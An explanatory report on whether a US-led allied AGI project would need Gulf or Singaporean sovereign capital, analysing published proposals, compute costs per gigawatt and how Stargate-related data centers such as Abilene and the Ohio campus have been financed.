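# Does an Allied AGI Project Need Foreign Sovereign Capital?

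## What is an allied AGI project, and what counts as foreign sovereign capital?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, but some definitions are stricter than others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes that several governments build AGI together, uses a strict one. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

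An allied AGI project would be a joint effort by the United States and chosen partner states to build AGI, either directly or through private companies. Nobody has set one up. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a "super intelligence" initiative, but IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes a program to speed up scientific discovery and widen researchers' access to computing, not a joint effort to build AGI.

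An allied AGI project would need money for frontier compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Someone has to pay for the buildings and chips before they earn anything. Today some of that money comes from foreign governments, mainly through state investment funds in the Gulf and Singapore. An allied project might need this money too, or might merely find it convenient.

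### What the published proposals assume about money

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The model is the F-35 fighter program, in which a private contractor builds the aircraft and partner countries are grouped into tiers by how much they pay and how much technology they receive. Belfield expects governments to borrow their share. Spreading the debt over several treasuries might cost less than having the US borrow it all, because lenders would see the risk as more diversified. Technology companies and large institutional investors would supply the rest.

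Belfield uses "allies" to mean liberal democracies, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and names no Gulf state. But the term "institutional investors" ordinarily includes sovereign wealth funds, the state-owned investment funds at issue here. Gulf funds could therefore invest in a project that their governments could not join.

Forethought, a research organization, models its proposed allied AGI project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries would buy shares in the project, with the United States taking 52% and the other founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that stay outside but agree not to train frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members, including companies. If the 10% is given away and everyone else pays the same price per share, the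 buyers of that 23% would supply about a quarter of the cash.

So this plan relies on outsiders, who may include any government that accepts the rules. Only countries would vote, however, and Forethought does not say whether a state-owned fund such as Qatar's would vote as its country or hold shares without a vote, as a company would, which is an important difference.

Cost sharing is the first reason Forethought lists for the United States to take part in an allied project. Forethought thinks this reason would matter less if American leaders came to believe that an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI-driven progress, was close, because they would then accept much larger costs. If that is right, how much outside money a project needs depends partly on what American leaders believe about AI, as well as on the cost of chips. Forethought describes its plan as work in progress and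 expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

European proposals are often called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. The EU, national governments and selected private partners would pay upfront, and the institution would later earn some revenue by licensing its models and renting out spare compute. Under this proposal, it could refuse companies with worrying ties to governments that its members do not trust. CFG's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, also accepted private co-funding only after rigorous screening. The original CERN, by contrast, takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

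CFG's initial members would be European states and close partners such as Canada, without the United States. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, also excludes the United States but estimates a very different cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. Government treasuries would pay most of it, with some money from pension funds, wealth funds and private industry. Countries outside the core coalition could pay for guaranteed access to the models but would not get full votes. Leicht calls the figure an informed guess and expects some readers to take the essay as proof that no one could carry out the project.

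Much of the gap between CFG's figure and Leicht's comes from the projects' different goals. Leicht wants to match the leading American laboratories within a few years, whereas CFG wants an institution that might one day work at the frontier. CFG's estimate also dates from 2024. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) hope that mid-sized economies can reach the frontier by pooling compute they already have or plan to build, but they concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

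On December 2, 2026, seven European governments and the European Commission launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts total initial funding at over €1 billion. That is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought necessary.

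None of these funding plans lists a Gulf fund as a source, but that doesn't show that a project could manage without one. Most of the plans come from people who have never had to raise the money they write about, and the governments that tried have raised about €1 billion.

### Three forms a project could take

A government could build the project itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb. It would own the data centers, employ or contract the researchers, and pay from taxes and borrowing. Foreign states that bought US Treasury bonds would still fund the project indirectly, but bondholders have no say in how the government spends the money. Belfield doubts that the US government would choose this route. If it had to nationalize the AI companies, it would either pay the market price, which runs into trillions of dollars, or seize them and face years of legal and political resistance.

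Belfield and Forethought both favor a public-private consortium, in which governments contribute money, land, permits and security, and companies do the development work. A foreign sovereign fund could offer to invest in the consortium directly, and the organizers could accept or decline. The fund could also own part of a participating company, and the organizers might have little choice about that.

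The remaining form is a merger of existing companies, under government sponsorship or pressure. In an ordinary merger, shareholders swap their old shares for shares in the combined firm, so the project would inherit the companies' existing shareholders, including sovereign funds. A fund with 2% of a company that made up half of the merged firm would end up with 1% of the whole. To remove the fund, the project would have to buy it out. The companies have already spent the fund's money on compute and salaries, so the project can't decide whether to take it, but can still decide which rights the fund keeps.

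A public stake would not change this. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. If the companies issued new shares to do this, a foreign fund that held 10% would still hold 9.5% afterwards.

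In practice the forms may overlap. Belfield imagines that a successful consortium could later absorb the remaining private projects, because chipmakers would sell the best chips to it first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. The consortium would then inherit those projects' owners, which is much the same problem a merger would face.

### Four kinds of foreign money

Foreign sovereign capital is money that a foreign government owns or directs. Only some of the foreign money in AI fits that description, and the states that provide it have very different relations with the United States.

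The Gulf funds attract the most attention. Abu Dhabi has Mubadala, a large state investor, and MGX, a technology investment firm founded with Mubadala and the AI company G42. Qatar has the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and Saudi Arabia has the Public Investment Fund (PIF). MGX is slightly harder to classify because it also manages money from outside investors, so not all the money it invests is Abu Dhabi's. But Abu Dhabi's people decide where that money goes, which matters more for questions of influence than who supplied it.

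The relevant Asian funds are GIC and Temasek, both owned by the government of Singapore. GIC invests the country's reserves, and Temasek is a state holding company with its own portfolio. Singapore is a close security partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, and it appears on neither Belfield's list of allies nor Forethought's list of founding members.

State-directed capital, by contrast, consists of loans, guarantees or equity that a government supplies through public banks under a policy or a trade deal. Japan's $550 billion pledge to the United States is the largest example, and South Korea has made a similar one. Both countries would be obvious members of an allied project, so their money would come from partners, whereas a Gulf fund's money would come from a state that most of these proposals don't include as a member.

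Private foreign money comes from companies, banks and individuals abroad, and it is not sovereign capital. SoftBank causes the most confusion because people often mention it alongside MGX, which also invested in Stargate, the data-center venture for OpenAI announced in January 2025. SoftBank is a Japanese company listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and run by its founder, Masayoshi Son, not by the Japanese government. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* names SoftBank and OpenAI as the largest equity investors in the first $100 billion, with Oracle and MGX also contributing. Only MGX's contribution is sovereign. But a private investor can also invest state money. SoftBank's first Vision Fund, raised in 2017, drew most of its outside capital from PIF and Mubadala.

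### How the money comes in

An investor's influence depends on the type of financing as well as on who the investor is. Suppose a project raises $3 billion in equity and $7 billion in debt to pay for a $10 billion data center.

Equity is an ownership share, which may carry votes or a board seat. Its owners receive the profit left after everyone else has been paid, and they take the first loss. If the data center fails and is sold for $8 billion, the lenders recover their $7 billion and the owners get back $1 billion of their $3 billion.

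Debt is a loan that the borrower must repay with interest. The lender normally has no vote, but the contract can give it rights such as a veto over further borrowing or a claim on the chips if payments stop.

Under a lease, someone else owns the data center and the project pays rent instead of the upfront cost. The landlord typically borrows against the promised rent, so the loan depends on the project's promise to pay.

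Vendor financing is money or credit that a supplier gives a customer. A chipmaker might lend the project $2 billion to buy its chips. The chipmaker makes the sale, but it can lose the money it lent if the project fails.

A backstop is a promise by a third party, the guarantor, to cover a lender's or owner's losses if the borrower or tenant cannot pay. The guarantor pays nothing upfront, and the promise can lower the interest rate substantially because the lender relies on the guarantor. A government that offers a backstop may therefore be able to draw in private lenders without putting up the cash itself.

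### The test of need

The test of need is whether someone would build the same compute without the sovereign money and, if so, how much later and at what extra cost. It is easy to show that sovereign funds have paid for something, but much harder to show that nobody else would have.

Suppose the same $10 billion data center has raised $2 billion of the $3 billion in equity it needs. A sovereign fund offers the last $1 billion immediately, for an expected return of 12% a year. A group of American pension funds would also invest, but they want 15% and need six months to decide. Without the sovereign fund, the project would pay an extra $30 million a year and open half a year late, but it could still be built. The sovereign fund's money is therefore useful but not necessary.

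Now suppose the pension funds decline and nobody else steps in. The lenders will cover only 70% of the cost of any data center, because they want owners to bear the first loss. With $2 billion of equity, the project can borrow about $4.7 billion and build a $6.7 billion data center. Losing $1 billion of equity has therefore removed $3.3 billion of compute. In this case the project does need the money, at least if it needs the full data center. A willing lender can't replace it, because the project lacks equity.

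Sovereign money that is merely convenient can also become necessary when time is short. A six-month delay may be a nuisance to an ordinary company, but a government that believes it is in a close race with China may see it as decisive. Anyone who calls sovereign money necessary because it is faster should therefore give some argument that the race is that close. The fund may also want more than its 12%. If it asks for access to chips or for a data center in its own country, the comparison should include those concessions.

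The example is small, which makes sovereign money look easier to replace than it might be across all deals. One investor can usually replace another's $1 billion. But if every sovereign fund withdrew at once, the same pension funds, banks and technology companies would have to fill all the gaps, and they could charge more for their capital or reach the limit of what they can invest.

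## How much money does frontier compute take?

The $10 billion data center in that example is small by current standards. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the largest sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that pays for chips, servers and networking equipment. The other $14 billion pays for land, the building, construction labor, and electrical and cooling equipment.

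A data center needs electricity for cooling and other overheads as well as for servers, so a site with 1 GW of servers needs about 1.3 GW in total. Epoch puts the cost closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. News reports seldom make clear whether they mean server power or total site power, and the choice can change the apparent price per gigawatt by about a third.

### What a gigawatt costs

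Other estimates of the cost without chips are roughly in line with Epoch's. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts US construction at $8–12 million per megawatt, or $8–12 billion per gigawatt. The brokerage Bernstein, whose figures appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, attributes close to a third of total spending to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total and transformers about 5%.

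Epoch's $44 billion does not include power plants. A project that can't get enough electricity from the grid also has to pay for new generation. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) cites the consulting firm McKinsey's assumption that generation and transmission cost $2.2–3.2 billion per gigawatt, which would add only 5–7% to the bill. Power limits where and how fast a project can build much more than whether it can afford to build.

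The cost per gigawatt has been rising. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gave an earlier estimate of $30 billion, with $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives $47 billion for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, slightly above Epoch's $44 billion. Newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so the price of a calculation may still be falling, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to buy them.

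OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, which a SoftBank subsidiary is developing, offers a rough check on these estimates. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026), the site would have 10 GW of capacity, and Nvidia was in talks to guarantee a $250 billion loan, or $25 billion per gigawatt, to cover OpenAI's lease and certain construction costs. Chips could bring the total to more than $500 billion, or over $50 billion per gigawatt.

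The total is not far above Epoch's $44 billion, especially since the campus will take years to build and will probably use later, more expensive chips. But the cost excluding chips is nearly twice Epoch's $14 billion. This may be because rent has to cover the landlord's interest and profit as well as construction. Or the 10 GW may be total site power, in which case the right comparison is Epoch's $30 billion and the Ohio campus looks very expensive. The $44 billion figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a project that starts now.

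At these prices, the €25 billion that CFG set aside for data centers would buy less than 1 GW. Leicht's $500 billion would buy about 11 GW if all of it were spent on compute.

### How long the chips last

A project has to keep raising money after the first $44 billion per gigawatt, because AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, even though the buildings last for decades. McKinsey assumes that owners replace the chips every four years.

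Epoch AI also estimates that 1 GW of servers costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year. This includes the purchase price spread over the life of each part, the cost of the capital tied up, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the IT hardware lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Electricity affects the cost much less. Epoch assumes that servers use 71% of their rated power on average and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including cooling, the electricity bill is about $0.6 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by around 7%, whereas replacing the hardware every three years would raise it by half.

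### Training, research and serving customers

Developers use their chips to train new models, run research experiments, and serve customers. These uses have different costs, and a joint project might not need all of them.

A large training run uses an enormous number of chips, but only for a few months. In late 2025 Epoch projected that within two years the largest run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit of compute. Microsoft's Fairwater data center should have the equivalent of about 5 million when complete, and cost more than $100 billion. The run would therefore need about half of Fairwater, or $50 billion worth of data center. If it took four months and the data center had a useful life of five years, the run's share of the cost would be only about $3.3 billion. So a project needs something like $3.3 billion if it can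 rent the capacity, and $50 billion if it has to build it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past growth continues, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power.

Developers use research compute to run the many smaller experiments that help them work out how to do the big training run. Increasingly, they also use it to run AI agents that write code and do some of the research. AI companies rarely publish how much of their compute goes to research, but a project that aims to build AGI would need research compute continuously, not for a few months at a time.

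A joint project could in principle refuse to serve customers and keep its chips for research and training. It would then need fewer data centers, but would lose the revenue that pays for them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. Customers paid for about 97% of the company's operating costs, including its research. If a project had no customers, governments or investors would have to cover all of its costs, so it might need more outside money despite being smaller.

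How much money the project needs for compute depends largely on its form. A government project could limit itself to training, research and running its models for member states. A consortium that sells shares, as Forethought proposes, would also have to serve customers, because its investors would expect a return. A project formed by merging companies would inherit their customers along with their data centers.

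### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are building most of this infrastructure. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its accounts support this forecast, showing operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September (Amazon, 2026). These figures imply net capital spending of about $211 billion.

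Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion for the year, about 60% of it on servers and the rest on data centers and networking (S&P Global, 2026). It spent $132 billion in the first nine months. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan.

The figures for the other companies are less certain. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a capital spending forecast of $175 billion for calendar 2026. That figure may cover the year to June 2027 instead, because the story reports Microsoft's quarterly forecast by fiscal year. Microsoft had also just changed how it accounts for long-term data center leases, which lowered the reported figure without changing its plans. For Meta, The Biggish gives an upper estimate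 of $135 billion, but that dates from early 2026. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its annual results don't give a figure for calendar 2026.

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Includes robots and satellites |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Depends on a very large fourth quarter |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | May cover the fiscal year to June 2027 |
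| Meta | Up to $135 billion | Estimate from early 2026 |

Together the four companies plan to spend about $730 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for more than 16 GW of AI data centers, but the real number is lower because some of the money goes elsewhere.

They are also running short of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's results fit that projection. Rijo calculates that the company spent 121% of its operating cash flow in that quarter. It also raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares.

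### Commitments are not cash due

Headlines about AI spending often give the total value of contracts that run for many years. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute. That is more than the four companies in the table will spend in 2026, but very little of it is due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the company's amended share-sale filing:

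| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

Only about 8% of the total is due in the first year, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) shows that Anthropic's November share sale raised more than enough to cover it.

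The commitments also vary in how firm they are. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights. But Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Even those payments are due only as the suppliers deliver, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so they start late if a data center opens late.

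Anthropic is at risk because its customers have made no matching promise. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said it plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. A joint project with government members might have steadier income, but a new parliament or Congress can also withdraw funding during a 15-year lease.

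Alphabet has similar obligations. Its filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), over five times its planned capital spending for 2026.

Adding such totals would count some data centers twice. About $121 billion of Anthropic's commitments will go to Google, which spends part of its capital budget on the data centers that Anthropic will rent. Google pays for the construction now, and Anthropic's rent repays it later. An estimate of how much new money the industry needs should therefore include either the construction or the rent.

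### Projects of 1, 5 and 20 GW

The useful figure is how much money an allied AGI project must raise each year. This section considers three project sizes, measured in server power. A 1 GW project would have one large site. A 5 GW project would be about the size of Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana. A 20 GW project would be twice the size of the Ohio campus, and perhaps comparable to a merger of several leading developers.

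The table uses Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt and spreads the cost evenly over five years. The higher estimate uses $50 billion per gigawatt, a figure derived from the Ohio campus.

| | 1 GW | 5 GW | 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $44 billion | $220 billion | $880 billion |
| **Cost per year for five years** | **$9 billion** | **$44 billion** | **$176 billion** |
| Total, higher estimate | $50 billion | $250 billion | $1 trillion |
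| Per year, higher estimate | $10 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Total if buildings already exist | $30 billion | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| Per year if buildings already exist | $6 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion |

These figures leave out interest, staff, electricity and replacement chips. Electricity would add about $0.6 billion a year for 1 GW and $12 billion a year for 20 GW once all the servers were running. If a project added a fifth of its capacity each year and replaced chips after four years, it would have to replace the first fifth of its chips in year five. This would add $6 billion per gigawatt and bring the 20 GW project to $1 trillion even at Epoch's lower price.

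An even five-year spending schedule is realistic for a large project but slow for a small one. The sites that Epoch tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. A fast 1 GW project might therefore need most of its $44 billion within two years.

The 20 GW project would also strain the electricity supply of most allies, because its servers would need about 26 GW of site power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 GW equals around 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. By that estimate, 26 GW would take more than three quarters of Britain's capacity. Most of a project that size would have to be in the United States, whoever paid for it.

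### Using data centers that already exist

If partner companies supplied buildings with power connections, the project would have to buy only the IT hardware. This would cut its cost per gigawatt from $44 billion to $30 billion, or by about 32%. The saving would probably be smaller in practice because some older buildings would need refitting for newer chips, which use more power per rack and need more liquid cooling.

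The saving is larger if the companies supply the chips too. A 20 GW project that took over 10 GW of running data centers would need $440 billion of new money ($88 billion a year) instead of $880 billion. However, those chips already serve paying customers, so the project would have to turn those customers away or keep serving them and have less than 20 GW for research.

The other option is to rent compute. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a contract that runs through May 2029, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which its filing describes as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

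Renting also does little to reduce the yearly cost. In Epoch's model, the owner of 5 GW has to recover about $43 billion a year to break even, almost exactly the yearly cost of building 5 GW over five years. The advantage of renting is that a landlord would have to raise the $220 billion instead of the project, though the landlord might get some of it from a sovereign fund.

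## Who has paid for Stargate?

OpenAI rents its Stargate data centers from other companies, which must raise the money to build them. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of Stargate's four founding investors, so Stargate is a good test of whether frontier compute has depended on Gulf money.

### What the founders pledged

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced a company that would invest $100 billion immediately and a total of $500 billion over four years. SoftBank would raise the debt, Axios reported, and OpenAI would run the business day to day. The remaining $400 billion would come from the founders, new investors and lenders.

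Figures for each founder's contribution leaked within days. Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would hold 40% of the venture, according to The Information. Data Center Dynamics, citing the same outlet, reports that Oracle and MGX would invest a combined $7 billion, while other reports give $7 billion each.

The $7 billion is more likely to be a combined figure than a pledge from each investor. Two pledges of $19 billion and a combined $7 billion make $45 billion, which leaves $55 billion of the first $100 billion to find. Data Center Dynamics gives the same gap, so it did mean a combined figure. With $7 billion each, the gap would be $48 billion. OpenAI's 40% stake doesn't settle the matter, because $19 billion would buy about 42% of the equity if the $7 billion is combined and 37% if it is per investor.

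The split of the $7 billion between Oracle and MGX doesn't seem to be public. If they split it evenly, MGX pledged $3.5 billion. At most, MGX pledged $7 billion, which is 7% of the first $100 billion and 1.4% of the full $500 billion.

None of this was cash yet. OpenAI had raised only about $20 billion in its history, some of it as cloud credits, so it would have had to raise most of its $19 billion first.

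### What MGX has paid in

The joint venture barely started operating. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes a May 2025 Financial Times report that Stargate had not invested in the campus in Abilene, Texas, which was supposed to be its first site. A month later Oracle's then chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that the venture was "not formed yet". Siegler also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it had not completed a single data center deal by July. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 the venture still had no staff and was not developing any data centers.

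There appears to be no public figure for what MGX has paid into the venture, and it may well have paid nothing. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) covers MGX's AI investments as of November 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, SpaceX and Aligned Data Centers, but does not mention Stargate. A short newspaper article could easily have left it out, but a venture with no staff and no sites would have had little to spend the money on.

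MGX has supported Stargate indirectly by co-leading OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, since OpenAI pays for compute partly with money from its investors. Some of MGX's money may have come from its own outside investors. MGX's first fund closed at $49 billion and attracted interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*).

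### Separate deals instead of a joint venture

OpenAI first tried to build and own data centers by itself. Its investors balked at the upfront cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. OpenAI therefore went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. Oracle agreed to build a very large amount of capacity, and OpenAI promised to buy $300 billion of compute from it over five years.

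OpenAI and SoftBank both wanted control of a planned 1 GW site in Texas, and they settled the dispute in a long meeting at SoftBank's Tokyo headquarters. Under the deal, SoftBank owns and develops the site, while OpenAI controls the design and has a long-term lease.

This is a fairly encouraging precedent for an allied project, because the company that supplied the money did not get to decide what to build. But OpenAI would have preferred to own its data centers, and neither MGX nor anyone else put up enough money for that. It had to rent them instead, which costs more in the long run.

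### Abilene, layer by layer

Abilene is nearly complete, and OpenAI has already used it to train its Astra-6 model, according to Oracle. The site therefore shows how companies have paid for a working frontier data center, while most of the other sites are still only planned.

Crusoe, a data center developer, broke ground on the site in June 2024, seven months before the Stargate announcement. It owns the site with the US investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure. Siegler, citing press reports from May 2025, writes that the owners raised $15 billion in debt and equity for eight buildings. Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion of cash. JPMorgan supplied most of the debt through two loans totaling $9.6 billion, so lenders covered nearly two thirds of the cost.

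Oracle leases the campus for 15 years, supplies the chips, and rents the computing power to OpenAI. In May 2025 it was planning to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. If OpenAI doesn't pay, Oracle presumably still owes rent to Crusoe and Blue Owl.

The buildings and chips together cost about $55 billion for 1.2 GW, or $46 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. Oracle's chips account for nearly three quarters of the total.

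None of these companies belongs to a foreign state. Sovereign money could still have come in indirectly, through the clients whose money Blue Owl invests or through Crusoe's shareholders. A Blue Owl client would normally have no say over the campus, but a large Crusoe shareholder might have some.

Abilene also suggests that a project can start without foreign sovereign capital, since construction began without Stargate or any pledge from MGX. But the site had trouble securing a tenant. Elon Musk's xAI walked away from a deal to use it because construction was too slow, and Microsoft then declined to take on the lease. Oracle and OpenAI eventually took the site, and JPMorgan made the larger of its two loans after Oracle had agreed to a 15-year lease. A tenant with a long contract seems to have mattered at least as much as another investor would have.

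### How Oracle is paying

Oracle has the largest bill of any Stargate partner because it buys the chips. In July 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to develop another 4.5 GW beyond Abilene. At Epoch's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the IT hardware alone would cost about $135 billion. The next campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, has all its permits, and Oracle expects the handover of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems there within weeks.

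On November 20, 2026, Oracle stated that it had secured all the money it needs to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. It added that any media reports to the contrary were wrong. The main sources, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), are:

- **New shares:** Oracle sold about 86 million shares at $116 each in early November and received $9.9 billion after costs.
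- **New debt:** It sold notes for about $10.0 billion at the same time. They mature between 2029 and 2046 and pay between 7.000% and 8.650% a year.
- **Suppliers and customers:** Vendor financing, hardware that customers provide themselves, and customer prepayments reduce the cash that Oracle has to put up.

Oracle told investors in October that it would raise no more than $20 billion from the markets for its fiscal years 2027 to 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. The November sales used nearly all of that, but $20 billion is only about 15% of $135 billion. Oracle's existing business and earlier borrowing presumably cover some of the rest, and suppliers and customers have to cover much of it. The statement gives no amounts for these sources.

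"Fully funded" is therefore a weaker claim than it might seem. If OpenAI supplies its own chips or pays in advance, Oracle needs less money but OpenAI needs more. OpenAI would have to get that money from customers, lenders or shareholders, and its shareholders include sovereign funds. Oracle's plan also depends on forecasts, and the company does not expect its free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of fiscal 2028.

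Oracle raised almost $20 billion in the ordinary stock and bond markets within days. The debt was expensive, costing Oracle $700–865 million a year in interest.

### Whose savings are behind SoftBank's money

SoftBank planned to bring its total investment in OpenAI to close to $65 billion by October 2026. This money buys shares in OpenAI, not data centers, but OpenAI can spend it on compute. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that SoftBank has been borrowing to pay for the investment.

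Earlier in 2026 SoftBank took out an unsecured $40 billion loan, and it planned to repay the remaining $25.9 billion in mid-September. That month it obtained a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from around 20 banks, having originally sought $10 billion. It also has a $10 billion margin loan backed by its OpenAI shares. It was considering selling $10–20 billion of junk bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider them riskier.

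Adding up these loans would overstate the new money, because SoftBank probably used some of the newer borrowing to repay the $40 billion loan. Bloomberg counts about $37 billion raised from bonds and loans in 2026 up to mid-September, which evidently excludes the $40 billion loan.

Most of this money comes from private savings. Banks lend their customers' deposits and money they have borrowed. Pension funds, insurers and investment funds buy corporate bonds, and SoftBank has long sold bonds to Japanese households. A sovereign fund could also buy some of the bonds, but only as a lender. The Saudi and Abu Dhabi money in SoftBank's first Vision Fund is separate from these loans.

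This way of raising money is a serious risk because margin lenders can usually demand more collateral or early repayment if OpenAI's value falls. SoftBank would then have to find cash just when OpenAI might need its help. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on September 14, after Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. SoftBank will find it harder to sell OpenAI shares to repay a two-year loan if OpenAI is not listed. A sovereign fund that invests its own money in equity has no repayment deadline, which is an advantage even if private lenders can supply the same amount.

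### The Ohio campus and Nvidia's backstop

The largest campus OpenAI plans to rent is in Pike County, Ohio, and most of the money for it has yet to be raised. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate it. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of server capacity for 20 years (OpenAI 2026). The 10 GW that news reports often mention is the planned power supply.

OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy and its lenders have to cover the construction costs until then. They need to believe that OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028 and the last of the capacity in 2032, and plans to pay from revenue and money it raises from investors. The project still depends on permits and financing.

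Nvidia has taken on part of that risk. In August 2026 it agreed to backstop the first 4.25 GW, with a cap of $105 billion and an option to extend to the other 3.75 GW. The backstop covers the land, power and buildings (the "shell") but not the chips.

Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) uses Nvidia's securities filing to explain how the company's backstop works. The backstop applies if OpenAI stops paying its rent or defaults on the lease because it is insolvent. SB Energy would then find another tenant or sell the assets, and Nvidia would generally cover any shortfall between the proceeds and a guaranteed minimum. For example, if the minimum for one group of buildings were $20 billion and a new lease were worth $14 billion, Nvidia would owe $6 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but that promise would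 be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, as each data center enters service, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. So it apparently does not protect SB Energy's lenders if a data center is never finished. Once the guarantee is in effect, Nvidia's exposure declines as OpenAI pays its rent.

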